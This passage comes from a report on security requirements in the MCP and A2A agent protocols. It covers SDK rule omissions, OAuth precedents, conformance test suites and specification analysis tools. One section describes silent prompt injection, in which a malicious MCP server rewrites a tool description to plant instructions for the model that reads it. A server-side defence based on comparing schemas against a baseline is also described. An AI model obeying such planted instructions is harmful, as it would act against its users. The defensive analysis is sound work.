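Most of the bugs that MCP developers deal with are more ordinary. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, examined 407 closed reports of problems in 107 MCP servers. They found a verified fix for 221 of them by reading the discussions and code changes. They could identify a specific repair for 197 of these, and sorted the repairs into ten groups. Repairs were concentrated in four groups: starting the server and setting up its environment, running tools, describing tools to clients, and documentation.

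Typical failures in such software include a missing configuration value, a package that lacks a required file, and log messages that mix with protocol messages and corrupt them. A server may also advertise one set of arguments for a tool while the tool's code requires another. Here too, two components interpret one request differently, though usually the only result is that the tool fails. The median fix changed two files and 59 lines.

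None of the four main groups of faults involves logins or consent, but such faults aren't necessarily rare. Users report a server that won't start, but they have no reason to complain about one that accepts the wrong token, because it still works for them. Researchers who find a security flaw usually report it privately, so it may never appear among the public reports that Taraghi and colleagues studied.

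Taraghi and colleagues also tested how well an AI agent could make such repairs. They collected 60 real bugs from 25 projects and gave the agent tools designed for MCP and feedback from a program that checked each repair. It fixed 34 bugs on the first attempt and 41 within three, compared with 18 and 26 for a simpler agent using the same model. The remaining failures often involved configuration, packaging, exact requirements for a reply, or changes that had to match across several files. Developers face similar difficulties with some of the security fixes. For example, the TypeScript token check rejects every request if they change only one of the two places that must match.

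## What happens to requirements that say SHOULD?

MCP says only that a person SHOULD be able to deny a tool call, so if the office manager's assistant calls a tool without asking her first, its developers haven't broken an absolute rule. How much this matters depends on what developers do with rules they are free to skip. An early measurement comes from OAuth, though it concerns a protection that the specification made mandatory.

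### A protection that providers treated as optional

In cross-site request forgery, a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request she didn't intend. If the request starts an OAuth login, a website may gain access to her account at the provider without her agreeing to it on that occasion. To prevent this, the client checks a random state value at the end of the login. The 2012 OAuth standard says that clients MUST protect themselves against forged requests, but only that they SHOULD use the state value to do so.

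*More Guidelines Than Rules* (Shernan, Carter and colleagues, 2015) examined how 13 large providers passed this duty on to developers. Battle.net, GitHub, LinkedIn and Reddit refused login requests without a state value. Six others, including Google and Facebook, only suggested the protection, and AOL, Microsoft and Salesforce didn't mention it.

The team then crawled the web for sites that used such logins, starting from the 10,000 most popular sites, following links two levels deep and visiting about 5.7 million addresses. They found OAuth login links on 302 sites, and 77 of those (25%) had at least one link without a state value. Popular sites did no better than less popular ones.

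The 25% figure is the share of sites that skipped the standard remedy in at least one place, and the share open to attack could be higher or lower. Some sites protected themselves in other ways (Hulu and ESPN used a mechanism in Facebook's SDK), while a site that sends a state value may never check it. The crawler also missed links that pages create with scripts.

The case studies help explain the missing protection. IFTTT, which links other online services together, protected its logins where a provider's documentation or code showed how, but not for Microsoft, Salesforce and Instagram. Microsoft and AOL had published sample code without the protection. Facebook's SDK included it, but the game developer Bungie wrote its own login code without it, and Facebook accepted its unprotected requests. Developers were probably not trying to save computing time, since 146 of the 180 unprotected links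 used encryption, which takes far more computation than generating a random number.

Shernan and colleagues argued that a protection must be mandatory if the standard already describes the danger and the remedy is known and easy to implement. The standard already used the word MUST, so they also wanted providers to reject requests that lacked the value. A provider can't see whether the client later checks the value, but the researchers reported that clients of the four strict providers mostly did so correctly.

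### Ten SDKs and 275 clauses

*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) similarly argues that MCP's designers kept most rules optional so that very different agents could use the protocol, and that SDK developers therefore left protections out. Of the 275 clauses the paper counts in the June 2025 version, 59 are unconditional MUSTs, 78 are conditional MUSTs, and 138 use weaker terms such as SHOULD or MAY.

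They then checked every clause against MCP's ten official SDKs. A parser listed each SDK's functions, the calls to them and the conditions around each call. For each clause, a language model searched this list, read the matching code and judged whether the SDK implemented the clause. If its confidence was too low, it tried new search terms, and as a last resort it searched the whole codebase. The 2,750 checks cost $541.87.

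The study reports 1,270 omissions. The percentages below follow from its counts:

| SDK | Unconditional MUSTs omitted (of 59) | Other clauses omitted (of 216) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 18 (31%) | 62 (29%) |
| TypeScript | 20 (34%) | 62 (29%) |
| Python | 17 (29%) | 76 (35%) |
| C# | 22 (37%) | 76 (35%) |
| Java | 24 (41%) | 82 (38%) |
| Rust | 26 (44%) | 90 (42%) |
| Kotlin | 36 (61%) | 111 (51%) |
| Ruby | 35 (59%) | 132 (61%) |
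| Swift | 35 (59%) | 135 (63%) |
| PHP | 42 (71%) | 169 (78%) |

The PHP figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper's text gives 202 omissions, which fits the 73 clauses it lists as implemented, but the two columns add up to 211, which is the number used in the total of 1,270.

### Does the wording explain the omissions?

Most of the omissions that Yang and colleagues found in MCP SDKs involve optional clauses, including 76 of the 93 in Python. They conclude that SDK developers mostly follow the mandatory rules and often ignore the optional ones. But by their count most of MCP's clauses are optional, so most omissions would involve optional clauses even if developers paid no attention to which clauses were mandatory.

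The requirement level made almost no difference to how often developers omitted a clause. Across ten SDKs, the 59 unconditional MUSTs should have been implemented 590 times, and developers omitted 275 of those, or 47%. For the other clauses, they omitted 995 of 2,160, or 46%. The omission rate varied widely between SDKs.

This result is surprising because Philippaerts and colleagues found that OAuth providers broke SHOULDs and MAYs far more often than MUSTs. One reason for the difference may be that they counted only the tests that applied to each provider, whereas Yang and colleagues checked every clause against every SDK. Some of MCP's rules are for authorization servers or concern what an application shows on screen, and an SDK may have no way to implement those. An SDK that lacks a feature also misses all of that feature's rules, both MUSTs and SHOULDs. Ruby's SDK, for instance, first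 came out in May 2025, shortly before the version of MCP that Yang and colleagues used.

The study also uses "optional" too broadly. It includes conditional MUSTs because a developer can avoid the condition, for example by building a server without a login. But once the accounting server has a login, it must check that each token was meant for it. If only the weaker clauses count as optional, the optional share of the specification falls from 78.5% to about 50%.

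### The notice that tools have changed

The paper's main example is the notice a server sends to clients when its list of tools changes. Under MCP, a server that has declared support for these notices SHOULD send them. If the accounting server adds a tool or rewrites a tool's description, the client needs the current list because the assistant's language model chooses tools by their descriptions.

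The TypeScript SDK sent the notice automatically. The Python SDK had a function for sending it, but the code that added a tool never called it, so each server's developer had to. Yang and colleagues argue that this allows silent prompt injection, in which a malicious server changes a description to include instructions for the language model that reads it, without alerting the client. They reported this to MCP's security team, which agreed that servers should declare the notice "as a best practice".

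But the attacker in this example runs the server that is supposed to send the notice. He can remove the call from any SDK or write the server without an SDK, so neither a complete Python SDK nor a MUST would have stopped him. Even if he sent the notice, it might not help. In MCP's diagram of the exchange, the client responds by fetching the new list, which would bring the planted instructions to the model sooner.

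A defence against a malicious server has to run on the user's side. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a program that checks tool calls, includes such a defence. The gateway compares each tool's schema with a stored baseline and grades any changes by severity, without relying on the server to announce them.

The missing notice still matters even when the server is honest, because clients may keep using an outdated list. The July 2026 version of MCP keeps the SHOULD and limits the notice to clients that have subscribed to it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now also state how long a tool list stays fresh, so clients that haven't subscribed at least know when to fetch it again.

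### How many of the omissions are dangerous?

Yang and colleagues had human reviewers check 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. On average, 14% of the flags were wrong, and 13.5% of the unflagged clauses were missing from the SDK. Python had the most wrong flags, with seven out of 20. The samples suggest roughly 160 false flags and 180 missed omissions overall. These errors roughly cancel, so the total may be about right, but an individual flag needs checking before it can be treated as a confirmed fault.

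The study's estimate of how many omissions are dangerous is much weaker. A second language-model step classed an omission as exploitable if it would let an attacker control the content or timing of a message. It classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable. Nearly every rule in a protocol governs what a program sends or when, so this test could exclude almost nothing. The reviewers checked whether omissions were real, but the paper reports no similar check of whether they were exploitable.

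Yang and colleagues sent 26 reports to maintainers, who confirmed 20. These included all three reports to MCP's private security channel and 15 of the 20 about the Python SDK, five of which received high priority. The reports about individual SDKs were public, so the team responsibly left out how anyone might exploit the omissions. Most of the confirmations therefore establish only that code was missing. They also don't establish much about the more than 1,200 unreported omissions.

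In one of the paper's detailed cases, the Python client checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not that the right authorization server had issued it. The client could therefore send one server a token meant for another. Maintainers gave this bug their highest priority, but it breaks a MUST NOT rule, so it's a poor example of the harm done by SHOULD requirements.

The other case concerns pings, short messages that test whether the other program is still responding. MCP had a requirement that their frequency SHOULD be configurable, but the Python SDK offered no setting for it. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could exhaust a program with repeated pings. Maintainers gave this report a much lower priority, and the July 2026 version of MCP removed pings.

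### Safeguards that remain below MUST

The current texts of MCP and A2A still leave several more important safeguards to developers:

| Safeguard | Requirement level | What the other side can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A person can deny a tool call (MCP) | SHOULD | The server can't tell whether anyone approved |
| The login reply names the authorization server (MCP) | The authorization server SHOULD include the name, and the client MUST check it if present | The client can see whether the name is there |
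| A signature protects the Agent Card (A2A) | The agent MAY sign, and the client SHOULD verify | The client can see whether there is a signature, but the agent can't tell whether the client verified it |

The Model Context Protocol's rule on human approval has the same wording in the November 2025 and July 2026 versions. The protocol also recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before sending them, so that users can catch data going to the wrong place. If the prompt only named the tool, an office manager would not see that the assistant was about to send a customer's entire payment history.

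Even developers who want approval prompts may not get them. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026), a changelog entry for an agent framework, announced in January that confirmation "now correctly applies" to MCP tools. Presumably some developers had already turned on the confirmation setting and assumed it worked.

The name in the login reply, called the issuer parameter, protects against the mix-up attack, in which a client sends a login code to the wrong authorization server. The client MUST reject a reply with the wrong name, and it MUST reject a reply without a name if the authorization server has announced that it sends one. If there is neither an announcement nor a name, the client goes ahead. A client with no other defence can therefore follow all of MCP's rules on the issuer and still be open to the attack, because the user's real authorization server did not include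 its name in the reply.

*Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026), the proposal behind this rule, stops at SHOULD because not every authorization server sends the parameter yet. The usual alternative is to give each authorization server a different redirect URI. But in MCP's preferred method of registration, a client describes itself in one fixed document, which can't list one for every authorization server the client might meet. According to Model Context Protocol, a future version is expected to change the SHOULD to a MUST, but no date is given.

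Agent Card signatures are optional for both parties. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for another agent framework, AG2, calls the card "the client's only source of truth about a remote agent". Someone who substituted a card could send the office manager's letter to a different address or remove a login requirement. AG2 supports signing and verification, but developers have to turn on each separately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's own SDKs also supply the necessary functions but leave developers to connect them.

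### Reasons to leave a rule at SHOULD

Agents do different jobs, so a rule that suits one may make no sense for another. An assistant that pays invoices should probably ask before each payment. A program that checks the weather every night has nobody to ask, so an absolute rule that a person must be present would make it violate MCP for no benefit. Yang and colleagues accept this point and give the example of an agent whose tools never change, which has no use for change notices.

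But a conditional MUST can often deal with this variety. The rule on change notices already applies only to servers that declare support for them, so a server with a fixed set of tools could leave that support undeclared. Changing SHOULD to MUST in that rule would then require nothing more of the server.

Adoption is a better reason to use SHOULD. If MCP had required the issuer parameter in July, clients that enforced the rule would have rejected logins from every authorization server that did not yet send it. Lauber's proposal makes a similar allowance for servers that send the parameter before announcing it. The underlying OAuth standard recommends discarding replies from these servers, but Lauber's proposal has clients compare the issuer name instead, because discarding the replies would block legitimate logins without making anyone safer.

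A premature MUST could also cause trouble for Agent Cards. Before signing a card, an agent has to put it into a canonical (standard) form, which includes removing certain fields that hold only default values. The client has to do the same before it verifies the signature. If one program keeps a field that the other removes, a genuine card fails the check, and a client that required valid signatures would reject a legitimate agent. SAML has long had trouble with canonical forms, which is a reason to get implementations to agree before making the check compulsory.

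Finally, the other side can't enforce some rules. The accounting server can't see whether the assistant showed a prompt, so changing SHOULD to MUST wouldn't help it refuse unapproved calls. RFC 2119 tells authors to use terms like MUST sparingly, where programs need them to work together or where behaviour could cause harm.

The exception for harm covers many safety rules, though, and MCP already has mandatory rules for clients that no server can check. For example, clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, which describe how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Such a rule gives customers and auditors something definite to ask a vendor about, whereas a vendor that ignores a SHOULD can always say it had a good reason.

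### Choosing a mandatory baseline

Yang and colleagues recommend turning a small set of important clauses into MUSTs. This seems sensible, but their examples are not the best place to start. They want SDK maintainers to insist on protections such as change notices, checks on who issued a token, and configurable pings. Change notices can't restrain a malicious server, the token rule is already a MUST NOT, and pings no longer exist in MCP.

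Shernan and colleagues proposed more useful criteria, under which a rule belongs in the baseline if it addresses a known danger and is easy to implement. Their comparison of providers also suggests choosing rules that the other side can enforce, since the MUST in OAuth's standard had little effect when providers accepted logins without the protection.

The issuer parameter meets all of these conditions. Researchers described the mix-up attack in 2016, the remedy is one extra value in a reply, and a client can reject a reply that lacks it. Duende Software (2026) notes that its authorization server, IdentityServer, sends the parameter by default, so its customers would have nothing to do when the rule became a MUST. Operators of other servers would need time to prepare, and the maintainers could help by setting a date. They already have a policy of keeping deprecated features for at least twelve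 months.

Agent Card signing is a harder case. A client can refuse unsigned cards, but then every agent would need to manage signing keys, including the freelancer who takes work from the translation agency. It would be easier to adopt a rule that clients verify a signature only if there is one, but an attacker who replaced the card could leave the signature out. To prevent that, the client needs to know in advance that the agent signs its cards and which key it uses. A business with a few known partners could arrange this now, but it is much harder for an assistant that looks for new agents on the open internet. Even a valid signature wouldn't stop the agency's agent from misusing the letter.

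Human approval protects against some of the worst outcomes, such as a payment to the wrong account, but it is the safeguard other programs are least able to enforce. MCP could require every host to let users mark tools as sensitive, and to refuse calls to those tools until the user approves. Requiring approval for every tool call would be too broad. Developers of unattended programs could leave the setting off, and a tester could check it by trying to call a protected tool without approval. The office manager would still have to turn the setting on and read what the prompts show her.

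## What does a passed conformance test show?

The developers of the office manager's assistant can't easily check whether their SDK enforces hundreds of rules, so they may rely on its conformance results. A conformance suite is a set of automated tests that compare a program's behaviour with the specification. The MCP project has an official suite and ranks SDKs partly by their scores on it.

### How the MCP suite works

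The conformance suite exists because SDKs in different languages can follow the same specification and still behave differently. In the talk *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*, Anthropic engineer Carleton (2026) asks how to ensure that a client built with the Python SDK behaves like one built with the TypeScript, C# or Go SDK.

The suite consists of scenarios, each of which runs one kind of exchange and makes several checks along the way. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* describes how it tests a client:

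1. The suite starts a test server for the scenario.
2. It runs the client and gives it the server's address and the scenario's name.
3. It records the messages between them.
4. It checks those messages against the specification.

The conformance suite tests a program only by what the program sends and receives. To test a server, the suite connects as a client, sends requests and checks the replies. When it tests a client, it can't directly check whether the client compares the issuer name in a login reply with the name it expected, but it can send a reply with the wrong name and record whether the client still asks for a token.

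An SDK can't run by itself, so its maintainers write an example client and an example server that use its features. The score applies to these examples. A company that builds a server with the same SDK may configure it differently, or write its own code for parts of the protocol.

Real servers may do much worse than the examples. In the talk *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, Dreyer (2026), an engineer at the MCP company Arcade, reported that 94% of 41,924 servers failed at least one of Arcade's compliance checks. Arcade sells server hosting and evaluation, and the figure combines very different faults. The slides list a failure rate of over 80% for checking the Origin header, which protects local servers from malicious web pages, but also one of 67% for a login document that they label a SHOULD. About a fifth of the 218,410 tools had an empty or incomplete description of their arguments, which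 is more likely to confuse a client than to endanger anyone.

### What counts towards 100%

MCP sorts its official SDKs into three tiers. Harper and Weinberger (2025), in *SDKs Tiering System*, proposed them because users had no standard way of knowing which features an SDK supported. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sets these requirements, among others:

| Tier | Conformance tests passed | New protocol features | Critical bugs |
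|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Before the new version of MCP comes out | Fixed within 7 days |
| 2 | 80% | Within 6 months | Fixed within two weeks |
| 3 | No minimum | No commitment | No requirement |

The Model Context Protocol project has placed four SDKs in Tier 1, including those for Python, TypeScript and Go. In August 2026 it listed Java and Ruby in Tier 2, and Swift and PHP in Tier 3.

The percentage covers only tests that the project considers applicable and required. It leaves out:

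- tests for versions of MCP other than the one the SDK targets
- tests marked as pending or skipped
- tests for experimental features
- tests for compatibility with older versions, unless the SDK claims to support them
- tests whose correctness somebody has disputed, until the maintainers settle the dispute

Extensions to the protocol don't count either. Most of these exclusions are reasonable, since an SDK shouldn't lose its rank over a test that may be wrong. But an SDK can break a rule whose only test is pending or disputed and still score 100%.

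Each SDK's maintainers run the suite themselves and publish the results, and a working group decides on promotions. An SDK may lose its tier if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks, and one such failure is enough to lose Tier 1.

The Model Context Protocol's April 2026 audit procedure, *MCP SDK Tier Audit*, scores clients and servers separately, and each has to reach the tier's threshold. However, if nobody supplies a client to test, the auditor records a gap but doesn't block promotion for that reason alone. The working group can still refuse the promotion, and probably would for an SDK that claimed to support clients.

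### Ten requirements and two tests

A pass rate means little if the test suite has fallen behind the specification. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledged that an SDK could count as fully compliant while missing major features, and adopted a rule, Specification Enhancement Proposal 2484 (SEP-2484), to prevent this.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a new protocol feature that changes what other programs can observe can't become final until the conformance suite has a scenario for it and the proposal's example implementation passes that scenario. A separate traceability file has to list every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal, and name a check for each one or give a reason for having none.

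SEP-2484 exempts changes without observable behaviour, including advice on hardening (making a program more resistant to attack). It isn't retroactive, so rules from older proposals get tests only if somebody volunteers to write them. It also requires no security tests beyond those needed for a proposal's own rules.

The file has rows for SHOULD rules, but failing one of their checks produces a warning instead of a failure. But according to the Model Context Protocol's *AGENTS.md*, the suite's guide for contributors, automated test runs treat warnings as failures, so Tier 1 SDKs have to satisfy the tested SHOULDs as well. SDK developers may therefore face more pressure to follow a SHOULD with a test than a MUST without one.

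SEP-2484 considers a proposal with ten MUSTs, eight of which are excluded from testing. The proposal's traceability file has a row for each MUST. Two rows name a check, and eight give a reason why there is no check. The file is therefore complete and doesn't stop the proposal from becoming final. An SDK that passes both checks scores 100%, even if it breaks all eight untested rules.

The project regards such a file as a warning sign. The rules may be hard to test, or the author may have stopped early, in which case the proposal's sponsor should object. The sponsor, a maintainer who steers the proposal through the process, also decides which sentences count as requirements. This relies heavily on one person's interpretation, though the file is public and anyone can dispute an exclusion.

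The real files aren't as bad as the example, but they leave many requirements untested. In June 2026, *Conformance Coverage*, a page from the independent SDK mcpkit, reproduced the official files for 12 proposals. They list 79 requirements with tests, 78 excluded from testing and two still waiting for a test. Eighteen of the exclusions concern rules that the project has since replaced or moved to an extension. Without those, the tests cover 79 of 141 requirements, or 56%.

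Some of the excluded rules matter for safety:

| Requirement without a test | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Caches MUST NOT be shared between different authorizations | This happens inside the client or cache |
| Servers MUST control access to each tool, resource and prompt | Protocol messages can't test it |
| Gateways and other intermediaries MUST return an error when validation fails | The suite tests only clients and servers |
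| Authorization servers SHOULD include their name in login replies | The suite can't yet run a complete login against an authorization server |

If a client broke the rule on caches, the office manager's colleague could receive a list of invoices that only the manager may see. The suite can't look inside a client's cache, but whether a rule is "not observable" depends partly on how much work the tester will do. A tester could log in as two users through the same client and compare what each receives.

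Other exclusions weaken the test less than they seem to. MCP clients MUST keep separate credentials for each authorization server. The suite can't inspect how clients store credentials, but it does check whether they send one server's credentials to another, which is the harm the storage rule is meant to prevent.

### A perfect server and a failing client

An SDK's overall score can hide a large gap between its server and client results. The Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an official audit of the PHP SDK on August 19, 2026. The server passed all 67 of its tests, while the client passed 10 of 50. The client failed 38 of its 39 login scenarios.

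| Tests | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 67 of 67 | 100% |
| Client: login | 1 of 39 | 3% |
| Client: everything else | 9 of 11 | 82% |
| All tests together | 77 of 117 | 66% |

A developer who reads only the server's score would think the SDK was finished. The combined score of 66% doesn't describe any part of the SDK. The separate scores kept it in Tier 3, but it would have stayed there anyway because it had never had a stable release.

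The 38 failures are also less alarming than they look. Most seem to come from login features the SDK doesn't have yet, and a client that can't log in can't send its credentials to the wrong place. The danger is that developers who need a login will write their own, as some did with OAuth.

The PHP developers had listed all the login failures in advance. The suite lets maintainers keep a file of expected failures, and a run succeeds if nothing else fails. If a listed test starts to pass, the run fails until somebody removes it from the file. This is a good way to catch new bugs while old ones remain, but a successful run shows only that the failures are the expected ones.

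The 80% threshold for Tier 2 has a related weakness, because every test carries the same weight. Of these 50 client tests, 39 cover login. An SDK could fail ten of those, pass every other test, and reach exactly 80%. The ten failures could all be in checks on where the client sends its credentials.

A perfect server score doesn't mean that the server's login checks work either. In April, Dreyer complained that the suite's login tests covered only clients, and that month's tier audit procedure had no login category for servers. In June, the stated reason for one official exclusion was still that the suite didn't test servers as OAuth-protected resources.

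The server tests had no login, so they couldn't reveal that a server accepted tokens meant for other services. This helps explain how the TypeScript SDK could be in Tier 1 while it had the token flaw its maintainers disclosed in October.

Anyone who publishes test results can at least state what the tests don't cover. *Conformance evidence*, a page from an independent MCP server package, reports that two official clients passed its tests. It adds that the test program gives each client a ready-made token, so the result doesn't show whether the clients can find a login service or get a token from it.

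### Gaps in SDKs that passed every check

In MCPGuard, Sun and colleagues tested how much an SDK could get wrong and still pass. Using the example servers, they ran the official suite on Python SDK 1.26.0 and TypeScript SDK 1.29.0, and both passed all 42 applicable checks. A suite from the company Yaw Labs scored the two SDKs 96 and 94, and neither failed a required test. MCPGuard then found 13 confirmed gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript SDK. Neither suite had detected any of them.

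MCPGuard starts from the SDK's code. For rules about the contents of messages, it does the following:

1. It reads MCP's machine-readable schema and lists the constraints on each field, such as "required" or "between 0 and 1".
2. It reads the data models with which the SDK checks incoming messages, and lists the constraints they enforce.
3. It compares the two lists. A constraint that appears only in the schema is a candidate gap.
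4. It builds a message that breaks the constraint and gives it to the SDK. If the SDK accepts the message, the gap is real.

The rules about behaviour are in English, so MCPGuard gives them to a language model one at a time, along with the functions that seem relevant. The model judges three times whether the code omits a required check, and a suspected violation goes to review only if at least two of the judgements find an omission. The review stage examines the surrounding code and, where possible, runs a complete exchange to see whether the SDK allows the forbidden action.

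Only five of 39 behavioural candidates survived this review, compared with 27 of 44 structural ones. In one false alarm, the model flagged a function that didn't check whether a session had started, but when MCPGuard ran a real session, another layer of the SDK rejected the early request. The model's input had included too little of the code to show that second layer. This is a good reason to run the code before publishing a language model's list of suspected omissions, although Yang and colleagues' reviewers found far fewer false flags in their larger study of ten SDKs.

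The confirmed gaps look like this:

| Missing check | Python | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Format of a web address or other identifier | 3 | 12 |
| Format of an address template | 2 | 2 |
| Encoding of binary data | 2 | 0 |
| Numeric range | 3 | 0 |
| Required field | 1 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **13** | **19** |

Seven gaps occur in both SDKs, so there are 25 distinct gaps in total. Format checks account for 21 of the 27 structural findings. The columns differ largely because the SDKs describe their data differently. The Python SDK uses a special type for many web addresses where the TypeScript SDK accepts any text, while the TypeScript SDK enforces numeric ranges that the Python SDK leaves out.

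The gaps in required fields occur because the SDK fills in a default value when the sender omits a field that the schema requires. Later code can't distinguish that default from a value the sender supplied.

Most of the 32 findings are probably minor. A badly formed web address does no harm if nobody uses it, and SDK developers may reasonably prefer to accept it and keep the connection working. The five behavioural findings deserve more attention, since one is that the TypeScript SDK didn't enforce a mandatory authorization rule. However, Sun and colleagues withheld the details until the developers had fixed the problems. The developers reproduced and confirmed the findings.

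Sun and colleagues also checked whether the gaps existed in real servers. They sent malformed values to 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from companies including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. All 32 accepted malformed website and icon addresses in the message that opens a session. When the team requested a resource with a malformed identifier, 15 servers refused, five looked for the resource and reported that it didn't exist, and one accepted the request. The other 11 didn't offer this feature.

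The paper treats the 32 acceptances as evidence that SDK gaps spread to products. That's plausible, but the test can't establish it for any one server, because a server that never uses the client's icon may ignore the field, which looks the same from outside as a missing check. The 15 refusals are more informative, because they suggest that many products catch a malformed value where it would affect what they do.

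### Sending what the rules forbid

The official suite missed these gaps because its mandatory scenarios mostly sent valid messages, and a program with no checks can pass such a test. For example, if a tester requests an invoice from the accounting server with a token meant for that server, the server returns the invoice whether it checks tokens correctly or accepts any token. To find out which it does, the tester has to send a token meant for another service and see whether the server refuses it.

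A test of this kind, which sends something forbidden and checks that it is refused, is a negative test. It's harder to write than a positive one because the tester needs a program that can break the rules. A test client built on an SDK may block the forbidden message before it reaches the server, so the test doesn't show whether the server would reject it. MCPGuard avoided this by sending messages to the public servers without an MCP SDK.

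MCP's newer tests include more messages that should be rejected. According to mcpkit's copy of the official files, the suite sends servers altered state data and headers that disagree with the message body. It also sends clients login replies that lack an issuer name they had reason to expect. SEP-2484 is probably part of the reason, since it is difficult to trace a rule that something MUST be rejected to a test that never sends it.

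A negative test can still be too easy to pass. The OpenID Foundation certifies login software that follows OpenID Connect, and one of its tests checked whether an authorization server compared redirect URIs properly. The client had registered an address ending in `/callback`, and the test tried an address with a random string in place of that ending. A server that accepted only the registered address would pass, but so would one that accepted any address beginning with it, because the test address did not begin with the registered one.

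Innocenti and colleagues' research on redirect URIs exposed this weakness. A contributor who had heard them present the work proposed, in the OpenID Foundation issue tracker entry *Certification*, adding the random string after `/callback` instead. A server that checks only the beginning of the address would accept the resulting address and so fail the test. The working group supported the idea in October 2023, and the contributor opened a ticket for the change.

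Until then, a server could have been certified with the fault that the test was meant to find. The stricter test might also fail companies that had loosened the check on purpose. The contributor had overheard one developer say that the alternative was to register thousands of addresses, one for each customer. Failing these companies would be correct, because the standard requires an exact match, but the prospect of failing them may make certification bodies hesitate to tighten a test.

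The same contributor considered testing for the attack in which a client receives two login codes, but left it out because no specification clearly defined how a server should handle the address involved. A conformance test can only check an existing rule, so it can't repair a gap in the specification, but trying to write the test can reveal the gap.

A test can also have a bug that lets every program pass. MCP's guide for contributors therefore asks for a deliberately broken client or server with each new scenario, to confirm that the test catches it. For the issuer parameter, clients must compare two names character by character. The project's broken client first converts both names to a standard form, so it treats some different names as equal. It then asks for a token, and the test correctly reports a failure. If OpenID's testers had built a broken server that checked only the beginning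 of a redirect URI, they would have found the flaw in their test much earlier.

### The state of A2A's compatibility kit

A2A also has an official test suite, the Technology Compatibility Kit. In April 2026 the A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* still described tests for version 0.3.0. *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha1*, an announcement by the developers of the Java framework Quarkus, said that the kit for version 1.0 was unfinished because the specification was too. Their later *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Final Released* said that the finished SDK conformed to the kit, so a usable kit for 1.0 presumably existed by then.

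The April kit groups its tests by importance. An agent that fails any mandatory test isn't compliant. The kit tests login methods and features such as streaming only if the agent's card declares them. These tests catch agents that advertise something they can't do. But an agent can face fewer tests by declaring less, so two agents with the same label may have passed quite different tests.

To get the label for supposedly production-ready agents, an agent must pass all the mandatory tests, 85% of the tests for declared features and 75% of the quality tests. An agent with a login fault could therefore get the label, since login is tested as a declared feature. By default, though, failing any declared-feature test also makes an automated test run fail, so a team that blocks releases on failed runs would have to fix the fault first.

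The quality tests, which cover concurrent requests, unusual input and recovery from errors, never affect basic compliance. That seems too lenient for concurrent requests, since a test with one client at a time wouldn't have revealed the mixed-up replies in MCP's TypeScript SDK.

The kit also requires the agent under test to recognize messages whose identifier starts with a certain phrase and keep the resulting tasks running long enough for the test to finish. Without this rule, an agent might finish immediately and leave nothing to test, but the rule means the agent runs special code for the test that it wouldn't use with a customer.

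The A2A Project has since added *ITK*, a testing tool that sends an instruction through a chain of agents built with different SDKs and versions, using several kinds of connection. This is closer to how agents will meet in practice, and it should catch messages that one SDK writes and another can't read. It tests whether the message arrives, but not whether each agent along the way was entitled to pass it on.

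### What no set of tests can rule out

A passed test can't prove that a program always follows a rule, although a failed test can prove that it breaks one, if the test itself is correct. For example, the accounting server has to refuse every token meant for another service, but a test suite can send it only some of them. The server may refuse all of those and still accept one with an unusual format, or accept any token while it is short of memory.

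The order of messages makes exhaustive testing even harder. With 12 types of message, there are 12^5 = 248,832 possible sequences of five messages, even ignoring differences in what the messages contain. At ten sequences a second, a tester could try them all in about seven hours. For sequences of ten messages, the number rises to 12^10, or about 62 billion, which would take nearly 200 years at the same rate.

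Testers deal with this by choosing cases that are likely to fail. They can try values just outside a permitted range, leave out one required message at a time, or repeat an attack that worked on other software. The TLS study found serious flaws this way with fewer than a hundred sequences per program. But this approach depends on someone having thought of the mistake, and the SAML libraries kept accepting forgeries that their developers hadn't foreseen.

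A mathematical proof, like the one for OAuth, can cover every sequence, but only for a model and under stated conditions, whereas tests run on the actual program. A developer can use both, and should also keep a test for each known fault. A test for the missing token check in the TypeScript SDK would be a good addition to MCP's suite, since it needs only a server with login switched on and a valid token issued for a different service.

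## Can every party follow the rules and the guarantee still fail?

If A2A doesn't forbid a way of exposing the office manager's data, her assistant, the translation agency's agent and the freelancer's agent can pass every conformance test and still expose it. In 2026 two research teams searched for such gaps by modelling the specifications themselves. A rule can also stop applying without anyone breaking it, because programs that follow different versions of a protocol have to agree on one, which may not include the rule.

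### Searching A2A for missing rules

In their September 2026 analysis of A2A 1.0, Lotfi and colleagues assumed full compliance, meaning that each party obeys every MUST and SHOULD and turns on every optional safeguard, including signed Agent Cards. Even the attacker is a properly logged-in participant who sends only valid messages. A finding counts only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification and no rule at any requirement level prevents it. This excludes nearly all the faults in OAuth, SAML, TLS and MCP software, which came from skipped or disabled checks.

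Their tool, A2ABREAK, turns the specification's English into a state machine and then looks for holes in it:

1. A language model reads the text twice. One pass collects definitions, such as the states a task can be in, and the other collects sentences containing words like MUST, SHOULD or MAY. After merging the two lists and checking each entry against the source, the researchers had 929 statements.
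2. The tool drops statements that only describe data, such as which fields a message must have. That leaves 283.
3. It builds a state machine for each of six stages, from discovering an agent to ending a task. It then connects the six and removes duplicates, which gives a single machine with 37 states and 76 transitions between them.
4. A language model searches this machine for weak points, such as a sensitive step without a permission check.
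5. The tool tries to refute each candidate. It traces the steps through the machine, looks for a rule that forbids any of them, and searches the specification for the safeguard that is supposedly missing. People review whatever survives.

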